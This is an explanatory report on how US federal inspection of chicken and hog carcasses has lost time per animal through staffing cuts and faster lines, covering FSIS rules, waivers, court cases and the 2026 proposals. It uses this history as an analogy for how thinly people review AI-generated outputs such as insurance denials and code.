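# Line speed in US meat inspection and the human review of AI outputs

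## How federal carcass inspection works and why it is compared with AI review

In the United States, a government inspector must examine the carcass of every bird and hog that passes through a federally inspected slaughterhouse. The inspectors work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Carcasses reach them on a moving chain. Line speed is the number of carcasses that pass a given point, per minute for birds and per hour for hogs. The fastest chicken plants may run 175 birds a minute past a single inspector, which leaves about a third of a second for each bird.

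Under the New Poultry Inspection System (NPIS), which USDA created in 2014, a single online inspector looks at every carcass on the line. The Federal Register's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) also assigns each line an offline inspector, who leaves the line to check samples, records and hygiene. NPIS plants need a waiver to run faster than 140 birds a minute. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) proposes allowing 175 at every NPIS chicken plant. It reports that plants with waivers produced 33 percent of US young chicken in 2024, though some of them run below the speed their waiver allows.

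People who check the output of artificial intelligence (AI) before it takes effect can also have a fixed amount of time to divide among the items they review. For example, a doctor signs the claim refusals that an insurer's software proposes, or an engineer approves code that a model wrote. The software can double its output at little cost, but the reviewer's working day stays the same length, which leaves half as much time for each item.

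The comparison is weak in one respect. A meat inspector judges a physical object directly, while a person reviewing AI output judges a decision or a text. A language model can write fluently whether or not the content is right, so a glance that is enough to assess a chicken's liver may reveal nothing about whether a page of argument is correct. Inspection times on a slaughter line therefore can't be used as review times for AI outputs.

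### What the two statutes require

The Federal Meat Inspection Act dates from 1906 and covers cattle, hogs and other livestock. Its central provision, in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, requires government inspectors to examine the carcasses and their parts after slaughter and mark each one "Inspected and passed" or "Inspected and condemned". The plant must destroy whatever they condemn, with an inspector present. If it doesn't, the Secretary of Agriculture may withdraw the inspectors, and without them the plant cannot lawfully sell its meat.

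Congress left poultry out of federal inspection in 1906. The National Research Council's *Poultry Inspection* (1987), a review by a committee of scientists, explains that chicken was then a Sunday dish and most households bought the bird alive or merely plucked and bled, so whoever gutted it in the kitchen saw any abnormality. By the 1950s large plants were selling ready-to-cook birds to a national market, and Congress passed the Poultry Products Inspection Act in 1957. The committee found that Congress was responding more to these market changes than to any perceived failure of the earlier voluntary inspection. Buyers trusted the federal mark, and some localities would not admit poultry without it, so inspection helped producers sell chicken as well as keeping bad chicken off the market.

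The 1957 Act treats live birds and carcasses differently. The U.S. Code leaves the extent of live-bird inspection to the Secretary of Agriculture's judgement, and inspectors look at samples from each flock. After slaughter, they must inspect "the carcass of each bird processed", not just a sample. Neither this provision nor its counterpart for livestock sets an inspection time, a number of inspectors or a line speed, so USDA decides how long inspectors should look at each carcass.

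### What an inspector looks for

Inspectors rely on sight, touch and smell. In the traditional routine for a chicken, as described by the National Research Council, the inspector used the right hand to feel down one leg for bone disease, open the body cavity and turn the bird to show its outside. Meanwhile, the inspector used the left hand to feel the liver for texture and lesions and take hold of the spleen. The inspector had two to three seconds to do all this and make a decision.

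*Poultry Postmortem Inspection* (2019), an FSIS training manual, identifies two findings as public health concerns. One is septicaemia or toxaemia, in which bacteria in the blood, or their toxins, have damaged the whole body. The signs include pinpoint bleeding on the organs, a swollen liver and spleen, and wasted muscle, but no single carcass shows all of them, and some can have other causes. Poor stunning can also leave bloody fluid in the body cavity. Reddened skin can mean that the bird was still breathing when it entered the scalding tank and drowned there, which is a separate ground for condemning it. According to the manual, the diagnosis takes judgement.

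Inspectors also look for visible faeces. FSIS treats faecal contamination as the main way dangerous bacteria reach the meat, and it tolerates none on a carcass entering the chiller, where the plant cools the birds. Inspectors cannot see the bacteria themselves, so a bird that looks clean may still carry *Salmonella*, however long they examine it.

Much of the remaining work concerns wholesomeness. Inspectors watch for tumours, bruises and inflamed air sacs, and for dressing defects, meaning damage or dirt that the plant causes while plucking, gutting and cleaning the bird. These judgments can also depend on small differences. An inspector should condemn a bird that the scalding water has cooked down to the deep breast muscle, but not one whose surface has only turned white.

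A third of a second is too short for the two-handed routine, so NPIS shifts much of the work to plant employees. The eCFR's *Post Mortem Inspection; Disposition of Carcasses and Parts*, the government's online text of the current poultry regulations, requires them to sort the carcasses, discard the condemnable ones and do the trimming before the inspector sees the birds. The plant must then hang each bird by both hocks, with its back towards the inspector and as little swing as possible.

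### What an inspector may do

An inspector who finds nothing wrong passes the bird. On a traditional line, the inspector can also have a plant employee trim a local defect, or hold a doubtful carcass on a rack for the government veterinarian. If disease has affected the whole bird, the inspector condemns it. The plant may appeal, and it may clean some contaminated carcasses under supervision and present them again for inspection.

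Inspectors also have some power over the pace. FSIS requires a start/stop switch within easy reach of each inspector, but the power to order a lower speed belongs to the inspector in charge, the FSIS official responsible for the plant. The manual's grounds for using it include heavy birds that are hard to inspect, organs hanging on the wrong side, a high rate of disease and sloppy gutting. The NPIS rule, reprinted in FindLaw's *Maximum line speed rates under the New Poultry Inspection System*, similarly refers to the presentation of the birds, the health of the flock and signs that the plant has lost control of its process. The eCFR's *Post-Mortem Inspection* has much the same grounds for livestock. All of these grounds concern the animals or the plant, and none of the lists includes an inspector's tiredness or a rise in the number of defects an inspector misses.

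### Five terms for both kinds of review

| Term | Meaning | On a slaughter line | In AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | The reviewer's working time divided by the number of items that reviewer must pass | One inspector at 140 birds a minute has 0.43 seconds a bird | A doctor who signs 60 refusals in an hour has a minute for each |
| Sensitivity | The share of truly defective items that the reviewer catches | An inspector stops 15 of 20 diseased birds: 75 percent | An engineer spots 3 of 12 faulty code changes: 25 percent |
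| False alarm | A sound item that the reviewer rejects | An inspector condemns a healthy bird | A radiologist recalls a healthy woman after an AI system flags her scan |
| Pre-sorting | Removal of suspected defects by the producer or a machine before the reviewer sees the items | Plant employees take diseased birds off the line first | A program rejects code that fails its tests before an engineer reads it |
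| Process control | Evidence that a production process as a whole stays within set limits, as distinct from a check of each item | A plant scores ten birds an hour for defects | An insurer audits a random sample of refusals each week |

Time per item depends on how reviewers share the work. If *k* inspectors split a line of *v* birds a minute evenly, each has 60*k*/*v* seconds per bird. Going from 140 to 175 birds a minute with the same staff cuts that time by a fifth, and a plant would need a quarter more inspectors to restore it. Hog inspectors instead divide the parts of each animal among themselves. At 1,106 hogs an hour, the top rate in the traditional staffing table, three inspectors check the heads, three the organs and one the carcass. The carcass inspector has 3.3 seconds per carcass, and each head inspector has 9.8 seconds per head if the three share the heads evenly. These figures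 are calculations from the rules. For *Inspectors Have Seconds to Spot Disease on Production Lines*, a report for the journalism project News21, Lostroh and Albin asked FSIS how long inspectors actually had. An employee replied that operations varied too much to give a figure and knew of no tracking of inspection times.

Sensitivity is even harder to observe. Suppose 10,000 birds include 20 diseased ones, and an inspector condemns 15 of those along with 30 healthy birds. The plant's tally sheet will show 45 condemnations but not the five diseased birds that were missed, because finding those requires a second, independent examination. If the inspector passed all 10,000, there would be no false alarms and the sheet would show no condemnations, even though all 20 diseased birds had gone through.

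If plant employees remove most of the diseased birds before inspection, the inspector sees fewer of them, and a low count of condemnations could mean careful sorting or poor inspection. Hog plants under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS), the 2019 equivalent of NPIS, must also sort carcasses and identify defects before the online inspectors examine them (eCFR, *Establishment responsibilities under the new swine slaughter inspection system*).

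Process control works by sampling. An older chicken system that some plants may still use, the Streamlined Inspection System, shows the mechanics. At least once an hour the plant takes ten birds at random and gives each defect a weight. It then updates a running total:

new total = old total + weighted defects − tolerance, and never less than zero.

For dressing faults before chilling, the tolerance is 25, and the amount by which each sample's score exceeds it is added to a running total. The process counts as out of control once that total reaches 22. A plant that starts a shift at the prescribed 11 and scores 29, 30 and 28 moves to 15, 20 and then 23. It must then alert the inspector in charge, retest birds as they leave the chiller, and rework the ones that fail. None of the three samples was bad enough to trigger action alone, but the running total detects the drift. With two inspectors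 and the maximum 70 birds a minute, however, each ten-bird sample represents as many as 4,200 birds, so it can easily miss a rare diseased carcass.

### The argument under test

The case for treating the slaughter line as a warning about AI review has five premises.

1. The producer sets the volume. In FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)*, a proposal of February 2026, the agency would let hog plants choose their own line speeds according to their ability to maintain process control, though an inspector could still slow them. In mathematics, the release of hundreds of AI-written proofs at once bears on the same premise.

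2. Reviewers do not increase in step. The relevant history is that of the chicken plants, where the number of online inspectors went down as the lines sped up. Software teams that must review AI-written code are a second case.

3. Time per item therefore falls. This is arithmetic once volume outgrows staff. Insurance supplies the starkest figures, from doctors who signed automated denials in seconds.

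4. Below some point, reviewers miss more. Experiments on human inspectors test this directly, and the safety record of the faster plants tests it indirectly. Breast-cancer screening bears on it too, because there an AI system sorts the scans before radiologists read them.

5. The review still counts as done, so the mark or signature overstates the assurance behind it. The insurance denials matter here again, as do the approvals that people give to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

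People who know the slaughter line disagree most sharply about the fourth premise. FSIS says its inspectors can examine pre-sorted birds effectively at 175 a minute, citing the pilot project that preceded NPIS. Delmer Jones, a federal chicken inspector for 44 years, told Lostroh and Albin that the job was "completely impossible" at 35 birds a minute for each inspector, a fifth of that pace. For cattle, where inspectors reported having six to 20 seconds at each station, a supervising veterinarian told them the time was adequate. The two chicken estimates describe somewhat different tasks, since Jones was talking about lines on which inspectors did the sorting themselves. If pre-sorting works, inspectors may need much less time per bird than Jones did.

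A different reply to the fifth premise is based on process control. Perhaps food safety never depended mainly on looking at each bird, and a buyer can learn more from sampling. That may be right as a matter of public health, but the law requires inspection of every carcass, so a plant with perfect samples still needs a federal inspector to look at each one.

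## Chicken plants: fewer inspectors, then faster lines

The law requires a federal inspector to look at every chicken, but it lets USDA decide how many inspectors share the work. Among the regular inspection systems that preceded NPIS, the Streamlined Inspection System (SIS) allowed the fastest chicken lines. Each online inspector could inspect up to 35 birds a minute, so a plant needed four to reach the maximum of 140. The inspectors stood just past the point where the organs came out of the bird, and they examined the organs along with the carcass.

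FSIS arrived at 35 birds a minute through field and work-measurement studies of how long the SIS procedure took, according to the 2014 rule in the Federal Register. The agency concluded that an inspector could perform the procedure at up to that rate, which allows 1.71 seconds a bird.

FSIS had some control over line speed because it supplied the inspectors. A plant that wanted to run faster needed more of them, and it had to adjust its production if the agency could not provide them. FSIS later listed the end of this dependence as one of the benefits of NPIS.

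### The pilot project and the inspectors' lawsuits

In 1996 FSIS reorganised meat and poultry regulation around Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a plant identifies where hazards can arise in its process, sets limits at those points and keeps records showing that it stays within them. In 1997 FSIS followed with the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP), to test whether plants could take over part of the inspector's job without reducing consumer protection. The project included 20 chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants. Their employees sorted the carcasses, threw out those they judged unfit, and trimmed or cleaned the rest.

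The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the inspectors' union, sued the Secretary of Agriculture over the pilot's first form, in which plant employees judged each bird while federal inspectors watched them and checked samples. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled in *AFGE v. Glickman* (2000) that this broke the law, because the statutes require a federal inspector to make the decision on each carcass. The judges reasoned that watching other people inspect is not inspecting, just as watching pitches does not make an umpire a pitcher. FSIS still cites the ruling in its 2026 poultry proposal when it acknowledges its duty to inspect every bird.

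FSIS responded by putting a federal inspector at the end of each chicken line to look at every carcass the plant's sorters had kept. The union challenged this version too, but in *AFGE v. Veneman* (2002) the same court let the revised pilot go ahead.

The two rulings settled who has to look at each carcass, but not how long they have to look at it. The court accepted one inspector at the end of the line, and the revised pilot did not require a second when the line sped up. From 2007 FSIS let the pilot's chicken plants run at up to 175 birds a minute. Most of them ran slower, and their average was 131.

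### The 2014 rule

In January 2012 FSIS proposed to extend the pilot's method to chicken and turkey plants across the country. The new system, NPIS, would have replaced SIS and two similar systems and let chicken plants run at 175 birds a minute. After reading the public comments, the agency made NPIS optional in its final rule of August 2014 and lowered the proposed maximum for chicken to 140. FSIS said it wanted to see whether more plants could keep their process under control while they changed over.

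The 20 chicken plants from the pilot received waivers that let them keep running lines at up to 175 birds per minute. FSIS planned to keep the number of plants at 20 and to choose a replacement if one closed or gave up its waiver.

An NPIS plant running at 140 birds a minute was therefore no faster than a fully staffed SIS plant. Each of its lines had one online inspector and one offline inspector, while a line at the SIS plant had four online inspectors. FSIS estimated that if all 219 plants in its calculation switched, the agency would save a net $22.8 million a year. It put the public health benefit at $9.6 million, with a range of $3.3 million to $17.4 million. On these figures, most of the measurable gain would come from spending less on inspection.

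### The petition and the waivers

The National Chicken Council, a trade association whose members produce more than 95 percent of the chicken sold in the United States, petitioned FSIS in September 2017 to lift the limit of 140. It wanted waivers that would let NPIS plants run at any speed at which they could maintain process control. FSIS's *Petition To Permit Waivers of Maximum Line Speeds for Young Chicken Establishments* (2018) summarises the council's argument that the limit deterred plants from joining NPIS and put American producers at a disadvantage against foreign ones.

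FSIS denied the petition in January 2018. It already had a procedure for granting waivers and saw no need for another. It also said the council had supplied no data showing that online inspectors could examine each carcass effectively at speeds above those of the pilot. But in the same letter, the agency said it would consider requests from other NPIS chicken plants to run at up to 175 birds per minute.

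The criteria appeared in February 2018, and FSIS added to them that September. To qualify, a plant had to:

- have operated under NPIS for at least a year, in compliance with its requirements;
- meet the FSIS standard for *Salmonella* on whole carcasses, which allows up to 9.8 percent of samples to test positive;
- have gone 120 days without a public health alert, certain enforcement actions, or a violation of the rules that birds must bleed thoroughly and stop breathing before they enter the scalding tank;
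- show that the equipment or procedures behind the higher speed would maintain or improve food safety.

Once a plant had a waiver, it had to routinely run at least one line above 140 birds per minute, because FSIS wanted data from fast lines. The plant tested carcasses daily for overall bacteria levels and at least weekly for *Salmonella*, and sent the results to the agency. FSIS made the 20 pilot plants qualify again under the new criteria, and 18 did.

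In one part of the application, the plant had to explain why a faster line would not endanger the inspectors or interfere with their procedures. FSIS suggested safety protocols or the layout of the line as evidence. FSIS did not ask the plant to show how many defective birds an inspector would miss at the new speed.

FSIS stopped accepting waiver applications in March 2020, saying it would soon have enough fast plants to judge the results. Fifty plants held waivers by early 2023. The regulation allows waivers only "for limited periods" and for experiments, but FSIS has said that the existing ones will last until it finishes the current rulemaking. The plants that came from the pilot have had permission to run at 175 birds per minute since 2007.

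### How the time per bird fell

The table gives the maximum line speed under each system and the time each inspector has per bird if the inspectors share the birds evenly. The times are calculated from the limits in the 2014 and 2026 documents.

| System | Birds a minute | Online inspectors | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Inspection | 64 | 4 | 3.75 |
| New Line Speed Inspection System | 91 | 3 | 1.98 |
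| SIS | 140 | 4 | 1.71 |
| NPIS | 140 | 1 | 0.43 |
| NPIS with a waiver | 175 | 1 | 0.34 |

Between SIS and the fastest NPIS lines, the inspector's time per bird fell by 1.37 seconds. Removing three inspectors accounts for 1.29 seconds of that, or 94 percent, and the higher speed allowed by waivers accounts for the rest, about 0.09 seconds. The staffing change cut the time to a quarter, and the faster lines cut the remainder by a fifth, leaving a fifth of the original time. The larger cut came with the 2014 rule and could happen without any increase in line speed, though the public argument has mostly been about whether plants may go from 140 to 175 birds a minute.

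An inspector can see each bird for longer than a third of a second, but neighbouring birds are in view at the same time, so the inspector still has to divide their attention among 175 birds a minute.

Actual speeds were often lower than the waivers allowed. The National Chicken Council's *NCC Comments to FSIS Docket No. FSIS-2025-0012* (2026) include a survey of 40 chicken plants from December 2016 to May 2017. The 16 plants with waivers averaged 155 birds a minute, which gives one inspector 0.39 seconds per bird. When FSIS collected data in 2018 and 2019, it also found several waiver plants running between 140 and 160 birds a minute. Plants chose their speed based on their equipment, the size and health of the birds, and the number of trained sorters available.

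In the survey, 20 plants under the older systems averaged about 137 birds a minute and 20 plants under NPIS averaged 152, or 11 percent more. If a plant sped up by that much and also went from four online inspectors to one, the remaining inspector would have 77 percent less time for each bird.

Adding staff can offset the effect of a faster line on plant workers. After the union of poultry and meatpacking workers sued over the waivers, FSIS commissioned a study of injuries at the faster plants. The study found that the risk of muscle and joint disorders rose with the number of chicken parts each worker handled per minute, but not with the speed of the line where machines gut the birds. This was partly because the faster plants had put more people on the affected jobs or slowed those jobs down. But NPIS puts only one online inspector on each line, so every increase in speed adds to that person's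 load.

### Why FSIS considers the shorter time sufficient

The agency's main argument, set out in the 2014 rule in the Federal Register, is that birds under NPIS are sorted before they reach the inspector. An SIS inspector had to find the defects and direct the plant's employees to deal with them. The birds that reach an NPIS inspector are much more likely to pass, so FSIS considers a quicker look sufficient.

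A system whose inspectors catch a smaller share of diseased birds can still be safer if the plant's sorters remove enough of them first. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 birds in 10,000 are diseased, and that SIS inspectors catch 15 and miss five. Suppose also that an NPIS inspector, with less time, catches only half of the diseased birds that arrive. If the sorters have already removed 16, four reach the inspector and two get through, which is better than under SIS. If the sorters have removed only eight, 12 reach the inspector and six get through, which is worse. The two systems break even when the sorters remove ten.

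FSIS also argues that inspectors do more for food safety away from the line. Offline inspectors check hygiene and records. They also examine samples of ten birds for visible faeces, septicaemia or toxaemia, and lesser defects that the plant has repeatedly left uncorrected. The National Chicken Council goes further, calling carcass sorting by inspectors a "low-value" activity.

The obvious weakness is that the sorters work for the plant, which decides how many to hire and loses a saleable bird whenever they discard one. The plant also sets the line speed, within the legal maximum, so managers who gain from a faster line decide how much time the sorters have. A federal inspector's wages do not depend on how many birds pass. The inspectors' union fought the first version of the pilot because it transferred judgement to plant employees, and the revised version that won in court kept them as sorters.

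The offline inspector's ten-bird checks are the main safeguard against lax sorting. The offline inspector takes these birds before they reach the online inspector, so the samples measure how well the plant's employees are sorting. If too many defective birds get through, the inspector in charge can slow the line, which gives the plant a reason to sort properly. However, diseased birds are rare, and ten birds are less than four seconds of production at 175 a minute, so a sample will seldom include one.

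Consumer groups have focused on inspectors' loss of time. The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), which several consumer organisations and the plant workers' union signed, warns that inspectors on faster lines have less chance to notice faecal contamination. Inspectors can't report a violation to their superiors or to Congress if they don't notice it. The coalition quotes an FSIS inspector who complained in 2018 that lines ran "so fast it is impossible to see anything on the carcass". It does not identify the plant, the species or the speed, so the remark can't establish what an inspector can see at 175 chickens a minute.

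The coalition adds that plant workers may cut corners when the line speeds up, and that a punctured gut can spread faeces over the carcass. If so, a higher speed would create more defects while giving sorters and inspectors less time to find them. In the invented example, the number of diseased or dirty birds would rise above 20.

### The 2026 proposal

The February 2026 proposal to allow 175 birds a minute at every NPIS chicken plant would end the waivers and the criteria of 2018. A plant could use the higher speed as soon as it had joined NPIS and reassessed its HACCP plan. In the agency's middle estimate, 58 plants would speed up by 15 percent. A plant now running at 140 birds a minute would go to 161, or 0.37 seconds per bird.

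FSIS reasons that the waiver criteria have served their purpose, because it introduced them to find out whether plants could maintain process control at higher speeds and has concluded that they can. But it based that conclusion on plants that needed a good record to take part. The Safe Food Coalition cites FSIS figures showing that about 12 percent of plants producing whole chickens exceeded the *Salmonella* standard in the year to February 2026. Those plants would have failed the waiver test, but under the proposal any of them in NPIS could run at 175 birds per minute unless the inspector in charge intervened. FSIS gives recurring *Salmonella* positives as an example of when an inspector would slow the line.

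The waiver plants would also leave the testing programme that came with their waivers. They would no longer have to give FSIS the daily bacterial counts and weekly *Salmonella* results that the agency used to justify the change. According to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026), the proposal preserves all food safety verification activities, and NPIS plants would indeed still have to take microbial samples before and after chilling. The National Chicken Council wants to go further and drop the general requirement of one sample for every 22,000 birds, which it calls overly burdensome. At 175 birds a minute, the requirement amounts to about one sample every two hours.

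Under the proposal, FSIS would also define "maximum line speed" by the time an inspector needs "to effectively perform" the online inspection. In practice, this settles where on the line to measure the speed, which the current regulation does not specify. FSIS would measure it where the inspector stands, as its staff already do. The definition includes no number of seconds and no test of whether an inspection was effective.

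In the same document, FSIS asks whether it should allow speeds above 175. It notes that most European Union countries set no fixed national limit and leave veterinary authorities to judge whether a plant's speed is compatible with hygiene, animal welfare and proper inspection. The National Chicken Council supports 175 as a first step and then wants FSIS to abolish maximum speeds.

The comment period closed on April 20, 2026. The United Food and Commercial Workers union (UFCW) counted 42,000 comments on the poultry proposal and its counterpart for hogs. In July, the National Chicken Council's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026) described FSIS as still working toward a final rule. FSIS appears not to have issued one by the beginning of December, so the limit remains 140 for NPIS plants without a waiver.

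### What supports the word "effective"

FSIS had timed its inspectors for SIS. Its case for 175 birds a minute with a single inspector begins with the HIMP pilot, where the agency judged that inspectors could examine each carcass effectively at that speed. The agency also cites *Salmonella* results, the plants' other bacterial tests, records of violations and the ten-bird checks. In making this case, it cites no study that timed inspectors at 175 birds a minute or counted the defective birds they missed.

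The other evidence can't fill that gap. A low *Salmonella* rate may reflect good washing and chilling even if the inspector overlooks most visible defects. Federal inspectors write the violation records themselves, so an inspector who notices less may also record less. Because offline inspectors take their ten birds upstream of the online inspector, those checks measure the sorters' performance, not what the online inspector misses.

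The pilot also provides less experience of the top speed than the figure of 175 suggests. At the pilot's average of 131 birds a minute, an inspector had 0.46 seconds for each bird, a third more than at 175. The National Chicken Council cites a 2001 study by Cates and colleagues, who compared eight pilot plants before and after the change and found less septicaemia, toxaemia and faecal contamination afterwards. The study is evidence for the pilot's method as a whole, but it can't isolate what the online inspector contributed, and it was published six years before the date from which FSIS says it authorised 175 birds a minute.

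FSIS could test the effect of line speed directly by taking random birds just after the online inspector had passed them, having a second inspector examine them without time pressure, and comparing the results at 140 and 175 birds per minute. A moderate sample would be enough for common dressing defects. Serious disease would be harder to study. If two diseased birds in every 10,000 got past the online inspector, the second inspector would have to examine 5,000 birds on average to find one.

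In 2018, FSIS gave the lack of such data as a reason for refusing to lift the limit altogether. The council's 2026 comments again contain no measurements of inspectors working above 175 birds a minute, but they report that modern gutting equipment can run at well over 220. At 220 birds a minute, one inspector would have about 0.27 seconds for each bird.

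## Hog plants: the line-speed cap removed, restored and contested

Under traditional hog inspection, federal inspectors on a fast line rotate between the head, organ and carcass stations during each shift to even out the work. The inspector at the carcass station uses a mirror to see the far side of the carcass. A table in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets the number of inspectors at each station according to line speed. For market hogs, which are young animals raised for meat, the cap is the table's highest speed, 1,106 an hour.

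Plants may instead join NSIS and do the sorting. Under the eCFR, a plant must have written procedures for removing carcasses with septicaemia, toxaemia, pyaemia (an infection of the blood that spreads abscesses) or cysticercosis (tapeworm larvae in the flesh). It must also record how many carcasses its sorters discard each day, and why. The regulation doesn't set a number of inspectors for NSIS, but FSIS planned for up to three online inspectors, one at each station, compared with seven on a traditional line at top speed.

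### Seconds at each station

The table below assumes that an NSIS line has three inspectors and that inspectors at the same station share the work evenly. The last two speeds are the average and the maximum from trials that began in 2022.

| System | Hogs an hour | Inspectors at head, organs, carcass | Seconds per head | Seconds per set of organs | Seconds per carcass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 506 | 1, 1, 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
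| Traditional | 859 | 2, 2, 1 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Traditional | 1,106 | 3, 3, 1 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| NSIS | 1,106 | 1, 1, 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| NSIS | 1,276 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| NSIS | 1,450 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A traditional line with one inspector at each of its three stations may not run faster than 506 hogs an hour. An NSIS line at the cap sends more than twice as many hogs past three inspectors, and the fastest line in the trials sent almost three times as many. FSIS justifies this the same way it does for chickens, by saying that the plant's sorters have already removed most of the bad carcasses.

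Across all stations, inspectors spend up to 22.8 seconds on each hog under traditional inspection at 1,106 hogs an hour, and 9.8 seconds under NSIS at the same speed. At 1,450 an hour, they have 7.4 seconds. The smaller staff accounts for 85 percent of the drop from 22.8 to 7.4 seconds, and the faster line for the rest. The carcass station already had only one inspector, so its time stays at 3.3 seconds until the line speeds up.

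### The pilot plants and the 2013 audit

FSIS had tried this method at five hog plants in HIMP, the pilot that also covered poultry. It argues that the pilot showed inspectors could examine every carcass effectively at speeds above the cap of 1,106 hogs an hour. But the plants can't have processed many hogs at speeds far above the cap. FSIS estimates that in 2013 they ran at between 885 and 1,295 hogs an hour and averaged 1,099. The 21 traditional plants in its comparison averaged 977.

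USDA's own auditors criticised the pilot. In *Inspection and Enforcement Activities at Swine Slaughter Plants* (2013), the department's Office of Inspector General counted the citations inspectors issued to hog plants in fiscal years 2008 to 2011. Three of the ten plants with the most citations were pilot plants, including the one with the most in the country, which had nearly 50 percent more than the plant in second place. The auditors also found that in some 15 years FSIS had not properly evaluated whether the pilot improved food safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, questioned FSIS's evidence in the same year.

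The citation counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the pilot plants were large and the auditors ranked them against more than 600 hog plants, many of them small. Offline inspectors also did more checks in pilot plants, so they had more chances to find violations. The lack of an evaluation is the more serious criticism, since FSIS was by then treating the pilot as a model for the whole industry.

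In an evaluation published in November 2014, FSIS concluded that the pilot plants complied better with sanitation and HACCP rules than comparable traditional plants, had fewer defects unrelated to food safety, and had *Salmonella* results that were at least as good. The evaluation answers the auditors' complaint about the citations, but it doesn't measure how many diseased hogs the online inspectors missed.

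In 2015 the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, released affidavits from four inspectors with experience in the pilot hog plants. They said that company sorters failed to remove defects and that the lines moved too fast for proper inspection. Two inspectors from pilot plants, Jill Mauer and Anthony Vallone, told NBC News in December 2019 that unsafe pork could reach consumers under the new system. FSIS maintained that inspectors in the pilot had examined each carcass effectively and that offline checks did more for food safety. The inspectors had seen the work firsthand, but only at a few plants, and their accounts do not include a miss rate to compare with traditional inspection.

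### How the cap went and came back

The NSIS rule, which FSIS published on October 1, 2019, removed the line-speed cap for plants in the new system and let them choose their own speed, as long as they kept their process under control and prevented contamination. The agency reasoned that equipment, the size and condition of the hogs, and the need for process control would limit how fast a plant could run. FSIS (2019) also stressed that it could still slow or stop the line.

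UFCW, the plant workers' union, sued in federal court in Minnesota over both the reduction in inspectors and the end of the cap. In *UFCW Local 663 v. USDA* (2021), the court struck down only the clause on line speed. FSIS had asked for public comments on worker safety and then declined to consider them, saying it had no power to regulate the subject. The court found this arbitrary and capricious, meaning that the agency had not properly reasoned its decision.

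FSIS had previously held that it could consider the effects of its rules on workers even though it couldn't regulate worker safety. The court reasoned that commenters had no way of knowing the agency had changed its position, and that FSIS had not explained the change. It also found the rule inconsistent, because it required plants to file a yearly statement that they monitored working conditions.

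The court did not decide whether three inspectors were too few, or whether they missed more disease on faster lines. It left the rest of NSIS in force, including the cut in online inspectors, which had taken away most of the inspection time. The cap returned on June 30, 2021. The eCFR still printed the cancelled clause in August 2026, so a reader could easily conclude that NSIS plants had no line-speed limit.

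### The time-limited trials

In November 2021 FSIS invited NSIS plants to apply for waivers of the restored cap. Applicants needed a good record on food safety and humane handling, and no citations from the federal workplace safety agency in the previous three years. Six plants received waivers between March and August 2022, with maximum speeds from 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour. These six plants slaughtered about 19 percent of US market hogs in 2024.

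The trials were meant to fill the gap the court had identified. After FSIS found the first round of data too weak to use, contractors studied 574 workers at the six plants. With faster lines, the risk of muscle and joint disorders stayed the same or fell at five plants and rose at the sixth. As in the poultry study, the risk depended more on each worker's pace than on line speed.

FSIS also used the trials as evidence on food safety, comparing violations at the six plants with those at large traditional plants. During the trials, inspectors recorded violations in 0.73 percent of general sanitation checks at the faster plants, against 5.86 percent at the traditional ones. FSIS concluded that the faster plants often did better, except in record-keeping. But its figures also show that violations of the rules on monitoring hazards and correcting failures were three times as common at the faster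 plants, at 0.15 percent against 0.05 percent, though both rates are very low.

A better test would compare the same plants at different speeds. The court order made this possible by limiting all six plants to 1,106 hogs an hour for at least eight months before their waivers began. FSIS's comparison leaves out those months and covers only the period before the order, when the plants had no limit, and the period after they got their waivers.

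The *Salmonella* results have a similar weakness. On average, 1.63 percent of chilled carcasses at the trial plants tested positive, almost the same as the 1.66 percent in a national survey from 2010 and 2011. That is reassuring about the meat, but the survey was more than ten years old and covered the whole industry, so the comparison can't show whether *Salmonella* rates changed when these six plants sped up.

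FSIS has extended the waivers several times, and they now last until the current rulemaking ends. If the agency drops its proposal, they lapse.

### The 2026 proposal

In February 2026 FSIS proposed to remove the cap again for every NSIS plant. Its middle estimate of the net benefit is $253 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. The agency would save only $1.6 million. In the 2014 poultry rule, by contrast, savings on inspection were the largest measurable gain. By 2026 the agency had already cut its online staff under NSIS.

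FSIS has prepared for another lawsuit. It argues that *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) overrules the Minnesota decision. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court held that agencies reviewing environmental effects need not analyse those they have no authority to regulate. FSIS's argument is open to challenge, since that case concerned a statute on environmental review, while the Minnesota court faulted FSIS for inviting comments and then ignoring them. As a fallback, FSIS cites the worker study to argue that a cap does little to prevent injuries. FSIS would also abolish the yearly statement on working conditions.

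The trial plants would no longer need waivers or have to send FSIS their weekly *Salmonella* results. All hog plants would still have to take microbial samples before and after chilling.

By May 7, FSIS (2026) had counted 76,243 comments on the hog and poultry proposals together, 4,437 of them unique. It appears not to have issued a final rule on hog line speed by early December, so NSIS plants without a waiver are still limited to 1,106 hogs an hour.

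In the meantime, FSIS finished a different hog rule. *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026), in force since July 20, ended the requirement to cut open the lymph nodes under the jaw and feel the organs. In 2019 FSIS had given this job to NSIS sorters so that they would find diseases before the inspectors looked. It now considers the procedures unnecessary, because few hogs are condemned and the diseases that matter leave visible signs. Inspectors may still cut and feel when they see a reason to, according to The National Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026). The low condemnation rate only partly supports FSIS's conclusion, since it comes from a period when people still had to cut and feel. FSIS needs to show that they would have caught the same hogs by eye.

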